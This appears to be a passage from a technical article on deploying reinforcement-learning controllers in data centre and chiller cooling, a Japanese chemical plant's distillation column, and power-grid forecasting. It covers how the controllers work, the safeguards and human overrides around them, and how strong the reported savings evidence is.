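Other safeguards operate while the system is running. Software continuously monitors the plant for broken limits, and the cloud and the plant stay in constant communication, which presumably lets the plant notice if the cloud stops responding. If the learned system breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a sudden change to the equipment. The site's existing rules serve as the fallback controller. Operators can override any command and leave AI control at any time.

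Gamble and Gao don't report how often any of these safeguards acted. They also don't report any test like Microsoft's test of SOL, in which engineers deliberately fed in bad commands. The list shows what the designers planned for, but not how well the safeguards work.

Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of operation than the plant allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Even so, the reported improvement in energy per unit of cooling over the period before AI control rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data. Weather may also have contributed, since one operator praised the system for learning to use winter conditions to make colder water, and they don't say whether the comparison adjusts for the season.

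### Choosing among 100,000 actions

Luo and colleagues provide the detail that the two web articles lack. With Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, they ran two chiller plants, one for a university campus and one for a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, but it controls several chillers and must stay within many more limits.

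The program reads 50 measurements, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. Each action consists of 12 values. Some are setpoints, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller, and others specify how many machines to run, such as one, two or three cooling towers.

A neural network takes these 62 numbers and makes 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest or lowest values that certain measurements with limits will reach in that time. The team trained ten networks with the same structure, each with different random starting weights and a different ordering of the data. The predictions of such networks tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ for rare ones, so their spread is a rough measure of uncertainty.

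Every five minutes, the program goes through these steps:

1. It generates about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy 59 written limits on the actions themselves. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are further away.
2. The ten networks make their 25 predictions for every candidate.
3. The program removes each candidate that the networks predict would break one of the 24 limits on measurements.
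4. It chooses one of the remaining candidates by predicted power and spread.
5. It sends this action to the building management system, which runs its own safety checks and may alter the action before passing it to the equipment.

The filter in step 3 keeps a candidate *a* only if

μ(*a*) + α σ(*a*) ≤ *u*

where μ is the average of the ten predictions for the measurement, σ is their standard deviation, *u* is the limit and α is a safety factor, which the team set to 1. In step 4, the program normally picks the candidate with the lowest value of

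(average predicted power) + α × (standard deviation of predicted power)

Suppose the chilled water must not rise above 7.2 °C, and that only three candidates are left after step 1.

| Candidate | Peak water temperature (°C) | Temperature plus spread (°C) | Power (kW) | Power plus spread (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 ± 0.3 | 7.3 | 400 ± 10 | 410 |
| B | 6.9 ± 0.2 | 7.1 | 410 ± 30 | 440 |
| C | 6.8 ± 0.1 | 6.9 | 420 ± 5 | 425 |

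The filter removes A because 7.3 is above the limit. B has a lower predicted power than C, but the networks' predictions for B vary more, so the program picks C. Without the two spreads, it would have picked A. If the average predictions are right, including the spreads increases power use by 20 kW.

In 5% of decisions, the program explores. It subtracts the spread of the power prediction instead of adding it, which gives 380 kW for B and 415 kW for C, and then picks between them at random, with the lower number more likely to be chosen. This favours actions with more uncertain predictions, here B, because the networks would learn more from trying them. The program still can't choose A, because the filter removes it before exploration begins.

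Penalising an action for the spread in its predictions also makes the search less likely to pick one whose effects the model predicts wrongly, which is the mistake the optimiser made in the fan example. But the spread only measures how much the ten networks disagree. If a sensor sticks, they all receive the same wrong reading and may agree on a wrong answer.

Luo and colleagues don't claim that the filter guarantees the 24 limits will be met. It works if the predictions are right, and the building managers could tolerate small violations. A safety factor of 1 is fairly modest. If the true value followed a bell curve with the predictions' average and spread, a candidate that only just passed the filter would exceed the limit about 16% of the time.

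### Why this counts as reinforcement learning

The system uses the kind of RL that learns the value of each action, with a reward that falls as the plant uses more energy. Unlike a forecast of tomorrow's weather, these values depend on which controller chooses the actions. Power use over the next 15 minutes results partly from the current action and partly from the two that follow it, so the networks learn the value of an action when the controller that produced the data also chooses the later ones.

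No neural network in the system outputs an action. The team considered training one to do so but decided against it, partly because it would have been hard to make its outputs satisfy so many limits at once. Their "policy" is a conventional search program that uses a learned predictor. The building management system can then change the action the program chooses, and ordinary feedback controllers on each machine hold the setpoints.

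The system therefore falls between the separated and direct designs, and it keeps one important advantage of separation. The networks predict a temperature, and the limit on it is a number in a configuration file, so a manager can change the limit without retraining the networks. If the manager lowers it from 7.2 °C to 7.0 °C, the new limit will apply from the next decision. In the example, B would then fail the filter along with A.

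An engineer can also compare the predictions for the chosen action with what the plant did 15 minutes later, but this can check only one candidate in 100,000. Because the building management system may alter an action, the log needs to record both what the program chose and what the equipment received. Otherwise an engineer might blame the networks for the effects of a different action.

Luo and colleagues say one advantage of reinforcement learning over model predictive control (MPC) is that it doesn't need a detailed physical model of each building, but Google's earlier MPC system for server floors didn't need one either.

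### Savings on alternating days

The weather and the number of people in a building can change a chiller plant's energy use a great deal. The team therefore alternated daily between the learned system and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and averaged the differences, weighting each combination of temperature and load by how common it was.

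The learned system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, much smaller savings than the 30% and 40% from Google's data centres. The plants differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and this test was also much stricter. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller while preparing the sites, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. According to their records, the learned system kept most measurements within their limits about as often as the rules did.

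The savings at one site grew during the test. The team suggests three possible reasons: more training data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. The test can't show how much each contributed, and the fixes slightly changed the system being tested. Both tests took place in the months between the hot and cold seasons.

The system saved most in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the machines ran close to full capacity, which left the system few choices. The server-floor MPC, by contrast, saved most when cooling was hardest. How savings vary with load therefore depends on the equipment and on which controller the new one replaces.

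Some of the saving came from changing the setpoint for the water from the cooling towers. The rules held it constant, while the learned system usually chose a lower one. The towers then used more power, but the chillers used less, and the total fell. Once someone had noticed this, an engineer could write a better rule, just as operators at Google had learned from the earlier advice. The test doesn't show how much of the 9% or 13% saving better rules could have achieved.

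### Faults and manual corrections

The most serious fault Luo and colleagues report is that the early networks' predictions did not depend on the actions. The rule-based controller had kept many settings constant for months, so a network could predict the recorded data well from the weather and the load alone. The prediction error was low, but a search over 100,000 actions is useless if the networks predict the same result for all of them.

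The team found this by changing one action at a time and watching the prediction. For example, records showed that running two chillers takes more energy than running one at a low cooling load, and less at a high load. A network had failed to learn this if its prediction didn't change when the engineers switched a chiller off in the input. The team collected a few dozen such relationships from records and cooling experts and turned them into automatic tests. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

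To fix the fault, they cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions separate parts of the network, each with its own inputs. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but they accepted that to get a model that responded correctly to actions. The team that heated a house in Indiana had similarly put control ahead of forecast accuracy.

The limits caused trouble because building managers, who can usually recognise a bad situation when they see it, had never had to write down every limit as a formula. Some of the formulas conflicted, and at times the filters removed every candidate and control went back to the rules. The team then worked out which limits conflicted and corrected them with Trane. On other occasions, engineers comparing the two controllers noticed that the rule-based controller was taking good actions that the learned system's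 limits forbade. Engineers could trace these faults because each limit was a separate inequality that a person could read.

The team also wrote rules to set the number of chillers running, based on expert knowledge and past data, instead of leaving that decision to the networks. Chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so one should be stopped only if the others can meet the cooling demand for that long, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The search chose the other settings, but the system did not control the order in which the chillers started.

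The team also found missing sensor data, impossible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one reading, and limits written in different units from the measurements they applied to. Automatic checks caught many of these problems during operation. The team found others only when someone watched the system closely or when the plant rejected the system and returned to rule-based control.

One sensor fault led to behaviour that the team counts as an improvement. The supply water had to measure 45 °F (7.2 °C) or less at a central sensor. The chillers' internal sensors read 2 °F higher than that sensor, so setting a chiller to 45 °F gave a central reading of 43 °F. The networks learned this difference, and the system set the chillers to 47 °F, which saved energy and brought the central reading to exactly 45 °F.

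This is a good strategy only if the central sensor is the accurate one. If it was reading 2 °F too low, the water was above the limit. The learned difference can also suddenly become wrong when sensors are recalibrated, and the team recorded a large jump in readings after technicians recalibrated the chiller sensors. After such a correction, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, and the filter would not account for the change until the networks had learned from new data. Until then, the protection is the rule that returns control to the conventional controller when a measurement exceeds its limit by more than a tolerated amount. Either company could also switch the learned system off, but only a person at Trane could switch it back on.

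### Retraining on its own actions

The team retrained the networks every day, so each day's model chose actions that produced part of the next day's training data. They later trained only on data from periods when the learned system was in control, although they had about ten times as much from periods when the rules were. Networks trained on all the data had failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps, which use a lot of power, affected total energy. The rules varied these pumps too predictably for a network to separate their effect from everything else.

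As with the fan settings, this feedback loop corrects predictions that are too optimistic, but it can leave overly pessimistic ones uncorrected because the search avoids those actions. Exploration is meant to address this problem, and using it for 5% of decisions gives about 14 experiments for each day the system is in control.

However, exploration cannot test actions that the filter has already removed. Suppose that candidate A would have produced water at 6.9 °C, safely below the limit. Because the filter removes it, the plant never tries it, and only data from similar actions that pass can correct the prediction. A wide spread in the networks' predictions makes removal more likely, so the filter tends to exclude the actions whose outcomes are most uncertain. Excluding them is sensible for safety but leaves gaps in the data.

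Training only on periods when the learned system was in control also leaves out the hours after the plant rejects it and the rules take over. Those hours probably include some of the conditions that the system handled worst.

Daily retraining also means that engineers need that day's ten networks to reproduce a decision, and that a bad day of sensor data can affect the next day's model. The automatic tests offer some protection because they compare each new model with relationships that did not come from that model. Alternating days between learned and rule-based control also offered some protection, because a gradual decline in the learned system would have shown up in the comparison. A site that moved permanently to learned control would lose that comparison unless it still used rule-based control on some days.

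### A policy that writes to the cooling units

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further towards a direct design. They controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Every five minutes, a neural network received the sensor readings and output the fan speed and valve opening for every unit, up to 22 values at once. Software then sent these commands straight to the units.

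The network learned offline, meaning entirely from old records. The team had 20 months of data for one room and 15 for the other, nearly all from conventional PID controllers that had kept to a narrow range of settings. Training rewarded low energy use and penalised both high temperatures and actions far from those in the records. To make better use of the limited data, the team trained a model of the room to predict both forwards and backwards in time and required the two predictions to agree. In tests on a small installation, the policy saved less energy without this requirement.

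Once in service, the policy issues commands without comparing candidates or removing those predicted to cause overheating. The team averages each output with the previous four to avoid abrupt changes. The temperature limit exists only as a penalty in the reward, so lowering it would require retraining the policy, whereas Luo and colleagues could have lowered theirs by editing a number. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may not ensure safety under some conditions.

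As a precaution, the data centre's operator let the team control only 4 units in each room at first, then 6, and eventually all 10 or 11. PID controllers ran the rest, so a bad policy in the early stages could have affected only part of each room.

The trials ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. The team reports that the cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy relative to the servers than under PID control, and that no temperature exceeded its safety limit. Several details affect how much weight these figures can bear:

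- The team selected periods with similar server loads for the comparison. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, come from runs in late October and November, but the PID figures date from two days in early May.
- A longer comparison gave the policy two weeks in June and PID control the next two weeks, with 4 units in one room. The policy used less energy at every level of server load. This is stronger evidence than a few selected hours, although the two fortnights didn't alternate.
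- The measure covers the units in the server room but not the plant that chills their water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, which could move some of the cost to that plant. The team checked the speed of the water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water over a day or two and found little change, but didn't report the chillers' power.
- In the first room, the units' power fell from about 24 kW to 20 kW, while the servers drew about 578 kW. The saving is a large share of a small load.

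Zhan and colleagues compared their policy with rival methods on their small installation, which has 22 servers and one cooling unit, because the operator of a working data centre could not risk overheating. Their policy kept the air within its temperature limit. Two other learned policies used little energy but let the air exceed that limit. All three had the same access to the equipment, so the difference came from how the researchers had trained them, and nothing outside the policies prevented the violations. Zhan and colleagues' policy was also more efficient than Google's MPC method, but with only one unit to control, MPC could gain nothing from coordinating many units, which had been one of its main benefits on Google's floor.

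The team suggests collecting new data and retraining every few months. An auditor could then rely on tests of one version for longer than at the sites with daily retraining. But the new data would come mostly from the policy's own choices, and the training method keeps each new policy close to the actions in its data. Without deliberate experiments, a setting that the first version never used could remain untested for years.

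### Where other operators get their data

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that chooses the airflow setpoint. Meta trained it on records from thousands of sensors and on simulated data for conditions its buildings had not yet experienced. The company decided not to let a policy learn on the live system because mistakes could breach service requirements or make temperatures unsafe.

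A policy trained in a simulator makes its early mistakes away from the real equipment, but the simulator's accuracy limits how well the policy can work. Zhan and colleagues avoided simulators because, they argued, accurate ones are costly to build and still differ too much from real server rooms. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants, so they had to experiment on the real ones, within limits. No published trial has compared the three approaches at the same site.

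Trials on real equipment are still uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* classifies 28 studies of control methods. Of these, 18 used simulation alone and only 5 ran tests on physical hardware or in a working facility. The counts are approximate because one person classified the studies from their abstracts. They also exclude unpublished work, and a company can run a learned controller for years without publishing anything about it.

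## A Japanese chemical plant where a learned policy moves the valves

Since 2022, a learned policy has set two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators had been doing this by hand because no automatic controller there had worked. The learned controllers in the cooling trials, by contrast, replaced rules or PID loops that already worked. The Yokkaichi plant is therefore the strongest industrial case for the direct design.

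The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR sold its synthetic rubber business, now called ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplied the learning method, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018.

### Why operators moved the valves by hand

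The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates substances by boiling point, but the other substances in this mixture boil at nearly the same temperature as butadiene, so small disturbances can spoil the product. The column runs on steam, which costs money, and on waste heat. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. They adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

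Rain or snow can change the air temperature suddenly and upset the column. In a joint statement with JSR, Yokogawa (2022) said the usual controllers struggle with this because PID control handles several disturbances at once poorly, and advanced process control (APC) handles rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material poorly. APC uses a mathematical model of the process to send setpoints to the PID loops. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall failed attempts to automate these valves with APC and with the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run its ordinary loops.

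### How the method learns

FKDPP is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how good each situation is. The value *V* of a situation *s* is

*V*(*s*) = max E[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)]

where *r* is the reward for the next step, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over what might happen, and "max" means that the program acts as well as possible.

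Ordinary reinforcement learning can need a vast number of trials. FKDPP reduces that number by limiting how much the policy changes at each update, so one misleading batch of data can't undo earlier learning. It also uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are, to estimate the value of a new situation from those in earlier data.

The word "factorial" refers to splitting the space of actions into smaller parts, which avoids searching every combination of valve moves. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten have almost 10 million. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) used this approach in a close relative of FKDPP. They tested it on a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate from ethylene, acetic acid and oxygen. The policy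 learned to run the simulated plant without being given a model of it, and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller.

A smaller experiment shows the learning in more detail. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used FKDPP's parent method on a real training rig with three water tanks. Water flows from the top tank through the middle one to the bottom one, and the program has to hold the bottom tank at 30% by adjusting a valve that feeds the top. Every two seconds it changes the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points and receives the reward

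*R* = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

A level of 30% earned 3 points and a level of 20% earned 2. Each trial started with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 steps. The program updated its policy after each trial and finished learning after 30 trials, or about four hours.

| Controller | Time to settle | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 s | 29.96% |
| Learned policy, 6 inputs | did not settle | 26.56 ± 11.95% |
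| Learned policy, 24 inputs | 82 s | 31.36 ± 1.49% |

Both policies used the same six measurements, but the first read them once per step, while the second read them four times and could therefore detect how fast the levels were changing. The second policy learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the water reached 30%, which avoided the overshoot that delayed the PID controller.

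The PID controller ended closer to the target, as expected from its integral term. It was a fairly weak baseline for comparing speed, because Takami and colleagues tuned it with a textbook method from 1942 that often produces overshoot.

### From the simulator to the live valves

Yokogawa and JSR began work on the column in August 2020, about 17 months before the policy took control. They first built a simulator of the column from the plant's design information, and the policy learned by trial and error in that simulator.

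Engineers then checked the policy against past operating data to see whether its outputs were stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Such a replay can expose an absurd command, but it can't show how the column would have responded to commands other than those actually given. Next, experienced operators judged whether they were satisfied with the policy's instructions on live data.

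For six months the policy only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If engineers found the policy's behaviour hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, they returned it to training. The policy sent valve positions itself only after this advisory period.

Written limits restricted what the policy could output, and the plant kept its existing DCS alarms and interlocks active. An interlock blocks an operation unless certain conditions hold. The control system works alongside emergency shutdown equipment, and operators could switch the policy off at any time. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025), a review of the research, stresses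 the importance of building safety constraints into the learning itself, whereas the limits and interlocks at Yokkaichi don't depend on what the policy has learned.

Switching off the policy returns the column to normal DCS operation, in which an operator used to adjust these two valves every 15 minutes. The fallback therefore depends on human skill. ENEOS Materials names the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's severe problems, and operators who rarely move the valves will probably get worse at it. The fallback may weaken the longer the policy works well, unless the plant schedules manual control for practice.

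### Quality, steam and workload

The policy first controlled the column from 17 January to 21 February 2022, a total of 840 hours. The companies reported that all the product met its specification and that the column basically needed only monitoring. Operators would otherwise have adjusted the column about 3,360 times, once every 15 minutes.

At first, some operators phoned a member of the production team, several times in all, to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not considered. Staff now say they are comfortable with it and have learned from watching it. The policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, and staff would like to narrow that to about 2%.

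After roughly a year, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it ran stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that it cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant. The announcement doesn't give the amount of steam, the dates compared or any adjustment for weather and production. The chiller trials that alternated daily between two controllers give much better evidence of the size of a saving.

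The accounts also differ on how well the policy worked after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists among the benefits that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In Yokogawa's later case study, a new and more stable version went into service in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old version still worked and the team had a better one ready, but a year of operation with a revised model is weaker evidence of robustness than a year with an unchanged one.

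### What outsiders have checked

The results come from the companies that built, sold and used the system. According to the 2026 conference report, Sakura says the policy has run for more than four years without "model-related problems". Yokogawa sponsored the coverage, and the phrase does not rule out problems with sensors, communications or the written limits.

The Japanese government subsidised the trial, and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency included the project in a collection of case studies published in March 2021. People still decided whether to use the policy's recommendations at that stage, so the case study doesn't assess direct control. The agency's 2020 notice to local fire authorities, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドライン等の送付について*, explains that the accompanying guideline helps plant operators assess the reliability of their own AI. No regulator tested the system under the guideline.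 The Yokogawa manager who proposed the trial and the JSR manager who agreed to it had served together on the committee that drafted the guideline.

Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* covers a 2025 industry award for FKDPP. A panel of engineers judged entries on significance, novelty and breadth of use, so the award reflects informed opinion, not measurement. The claim that it is the first of its kind rests on a survey by Yokogawa and, for the formal adoption, a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics.

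The publicly known facts support the claim that the policy works adequately, but they don't confirm the exact savings. A company that sells butadiene-based products has kept the policy in use for years, and it would have had a strong reason to stop if the column had often produced unusable material.

### What a separated design would have needed

A separated design for this column would need a model that predicts how the two valves affect the liquid level and the use of waste heat, including when the weather or the raw material changes. An optimiser or a written rule would then choose the valve positions. The simulator in which the team trained the policy was already a model of this kind.

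Speed is a common reason to train a policy instead, but computing time alone is unlikely to have ruled out a search over two valves at this plant. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) lists heavy computation for discrete choices, the treatment of uncertainty, and strongly nonlinear models as difficulties for optimisation-based control. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) points out that reinforcement learning does most of its computation in advance, so the finished policy needs very little while it runs. However, operators had managed this column with an adjustment every 15 minutes, and Google's chiller program compared 100,000 candidate actions every five minutes.

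Uncertainty is a better explanation. An optimiser usually plans for one forecast and corrects the plan later, whereas a policy can practise in the simulator against thousands of disturbances. An optimiser must also know the column's present state, including conditions that no sensor measures, but a policy can learn to act on the available readings. Both advantages depend on an accurate simulator.

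The engineers at the Yokkaichi plant tried to automate the valves with the tools they had and failed. The companies don't describe the model they used for APC or how long they worked on it, and they didn't compare the policy with a newly designed optimiser. Researchers did compare a related method with model-based control in the vinyl acetate simulator, and the two performed about equally well. The evidence therefore supports using a policy where conventional control has failed in practice, but it doesn't establish that a separated design was impossible.

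The government's case collection also includes a system closer to a learned predictor with a separate controller. ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks trained a model on past plant data to predict future product properties and flow rates, and used it to calculate operating settings that went directly to the plant. They required a warning when the plant moved outside the conditions the model had learned. The entry for the JSR column lists no such requirement, although it does include a limit on the range of the policy's outputs.

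Reinforcement learning can also choose setpoints instead of valve positions. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) used the vinyl acetate simulator to train a program that read seven sensors and chose the setpoint of one PID controller after the ethylene supply pressure changed. The PID controller still moved the valve. This approach would have suited the Yokkaichi column only if an ordinary control loop could hold the chosen setpoint there.

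### Auditing a small policy

How easy a policy is to audit depends more on its number of inputs than on whether it has two outputs or controls a whole plant. With six inputs, an auditor who tries every combination of ten values for each has a million cases to run, which a computer can do quickly. The auditor can then draw the policy's response as a map and look for odd regions, such as one where it increases the flow into a tank that is already too full.

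On the three-tank rig, however, the policy with six inputs failed and the one with 24 worked. Testing ten values of each of 24 inputs would take 10²⁴ cases, far too many to run. Readings half a second apart are closely related, so the auditor could replace each set of four readings with a level and a rate of change. That leaves 12 quantities and a trillion cases, which would take about 12 days to run at a million cases a second. The companies haven't said how many inputs the Yokkaichi policy uses, but its inputs include the feed rate and temperatures.

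Even a complete map wouldn't show whether a surprising valve movement is good. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among FKDPP's benefits, while plant staff praise valve movements that humans would never think of. An engineer may be able to explain such a movement afterwards, as Takami and colleagues did for the early closing of the valve on their rig, but the explanation is an interpretation of the policy's behaviour, not a rule the policy follows.

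Other features of this deployment make an audit easier. Engineers trained the policy in a simulator and introduced a new version as a separate step, so a test result applies to a known version while that version is in service. The policy also controls only two valves on one column, so a fault in it starts there, while the rest of the plant runs under its usual controls.

### Gas processing and later products

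Yokogawa has since applied FKDPP to a larger task. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses amine to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam to clean the amine for reuse. The engineers again trained the agents in a simulator and connected them to the existing control system, this time in three phases.

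In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, power use fell by about 5%, and there were fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement. Using several agents on connected equipment creates a problem the Yokkaichi column didn't have, because each agent changes the conditions the others respond to. Testing them one at a time would miss faults that arise only from their combined actions.

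Yokogawa also sells the learning method for use on small industrial controllers, but warns buyers that training "does not guarantee the generation of the best control model" and that performance depends on the equipment and the quality of the data. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022), by researchers connected with the project, presents an algorithm that keeps improving even when engineers have chosen its settings poorly. A customer who adopts a learned policy to avoid tuning a conventional controller may therefore still have to tune the learning algorithm.

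The companies report no accident or failed deployment at Yokkaichi or Fadhili. According to Control Global, operators never had to take over during the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi. The companies' accounts omit how often operators have switched off the policy at Yokkaichi since the trial, or the agents at Fadhili, and how often a written limit blocked a command at either plant. Those counts would be better evidence of the policies' reliability than the absence of a reported accident, because interlocks and attentive operators can prevent an accident even when a policy often makes mistakes.

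## Power grids: forecasts for dispatch and agents that switch lines

Grid operators use the separated design every day. They forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and an optimisation program turns the forecasts into a schedule for the power stations. People in a control room approve the schedule, watch the network and step in when something goes wrong. Since 2019, researchers have also been training agents to control simulated grids, mainly by switching lines and rearranging connections within substations, which scheduling programs mostly don't control.

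### Scheduling two power stations

Grid operators must at all times keep every line below the load at which it overheats, hold the voltage within a safe range, and match generation to demand, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). They also typically follow the N-1 standard, under which the grid must stay secure if any single component fails.

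Suppose the forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow is a net demand of 1,000 megawatts (MW), which is demand minus the expected output of wind and solar farms. Plant A is cheap but slow, so the operator fixes its output a day ahead. Plant B costs more to run but can change its output within minutes. The program chooses their outputs, *a* and *b*, to minimise the hourly cost in dollars,

30*a* + 80*b*

subject to four conditions:

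- Supply meets the forecast: *a* + *b* = 1,000.
- The line from plant A to the city carries at most 1,000 MW: *a* ≤ 1,000.
- Plant B stays within its working range: 50 ≤ *b* ≤ 150.
- Plant B keeps enough in reserve to replace the largest wind farm, which produces 80 MW: 150 − *b* ≥ 80.

The answer is 950 MW from A and 50 MW from B, which costs $32,500 an hour and leaves 100 MW in reserve. The table shows what happens if actual net demand differs from the forecast by 5%.

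| Actual net demand | Cost with this plan | Cost with a perfect forecast | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 MW | $32,500 | $31,000 | 100 MW |
| 1,000 MW | $32,500 | $32,500 | 100 MW |
| 1,050 MW | $36,500 | $34,000 | 50 MW |

When demand is higher than forecast, plant B has to supply 50 MW that plant A could have supplied more cheaply. This adds about 7% to the cost, but the loss of reserve is more serious because if the wind farm then fails, the city is 30 MW short unless the operator buys power from a neighbour or disconnects some customers. When demand is lower than forecast, A can't reduce its output in time and B is already at its minimum, so the operator has to leave 50 MW of free wind power unused.

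Each megawatt of underestimate costs $50 an hour and each megawatt of overestimate costs $30. Ignoring the limits and the reserve, the cheapest plan schedules plant A for the level that net demand has a 50 ÷ (50 + 30) = 62.5% chance of staying below, which is slightly above the middle of the forecast range. Finding that level requires a predictor that outputs a range of possible demands with their probabilities. The level of caution is then set in the optimiser, where people can read and change it.

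Learned models are also starting to predict flows on the network. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes GENCO, a neural network that estimates how power will spread over a grid's lines. Its developers call it orders of magnitude faster than the classical tools. With up to 20 components out of service, it typically violated the conservation of power by about a third as much as DC solvers, which use a simplified, linear version of the physics. This result doesn't show that GENCO matches a full calculation, and predicting flows on grids with layouts absent from its training data remains an open problem. The French research institute IRT SystemX has run a contest for similar fast models, intended to assess the risk of overloads in near real time. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues,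 2025) reviews the results.

### Forecasts that change demand

A demand forecast can change demand. If the forecast for tomorrow evening is high, the price of electricity for that evening rises. A factory with flexible hours may then run its furnaces at night instead, so demand turns out lower than forecast.

Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. Let θ stand for the coefficients of the predictor, *z* for an outcome and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the size of the prediction error. Ordinary training assumes that outcomes come from one fixed distribution. Here the distribution D(θ) depends on which predictor is in use, so the expected error is

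PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ)

A predictor is stable if it does at least as well as any other on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, proved that repeated retraining settles at a stable predictor if the error measure is well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictor.

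A simple loop shows why the strength of the response matters. Suppose that demand would be 1,100 MW at the normal price, and that customers cut their use by *s* MW for every megawatt by which the forecast exceeds 1,000:

demand = 1,100 − *s* × (forecast − 1,000)

Each day, customers respond to the forecast, and the predictor then learns from the result, here by using that day's demand as the next day's forecast.

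| Day | Forecast, *s* = 0.5 | Demand, *s* = 0.5 | Forecast, *s* = 1.2 | Demand, *s* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,050 | 1,100 | 980 |
| 2 | 1,050 | 1,075 | 980 | 1,124 |
| 3 | 1,075 | 1,063 | 1,124 | 951 |
| 4 | 1,063 | 1,069 | 951 | 1,159 |

With the weaker response, the forecast settles at about 1,067 MW, the only value that comes true when published. With the stronger response, the stable value is about 1,045 MW, but the forecast moves further from it every day. On day 4, the operator schedules plants for 951 MW but needs 1,159 MW, an error far larger than the 5% in the dispatch example. The distance from the stable value is multiplied by −*s* each day, so the loop settles only if *s* is below 1.

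Separating the predictor from the controller doesn't remove this loop, because it runs through prices and customers, outside both parts. The forecasts would swing even if the dispatch program were flawless. Separation does make the problem easier to find and fix. An engineer can see in the log that the forecast errors change sign every day, and can add a rule that sets each new forecast halfway between the previous forecast and the latest demand. With *s* at 1.2, the forecasts then run 1,100, 1,040 and 1,046 MW, and the swings disappear.

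The loop also makes accuracy a less reliable test of a predictor. With *s* at 0.5, a forecast of 1,100 MW is 50 MW too high but brings demand down to 1,050 MW, while the accurate forecast leaves demand at 1,067 MW. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would prefer the accurate forecast, even though it leads to a higher peak.

Flexible demand can also steady a grid. RAND, a US research organisation, modelled one very cold week in Europe. Software that moved electricity use to cheaper hours had little effect on prices, but it increased reserves and prevented sharp changes in demand. Software that ran buildings' heating and cooling more efficiently more than doubled reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Whether real customers would cause swings in demand depends on how many respond to the same signal and how strongly.

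### A competition in running a network

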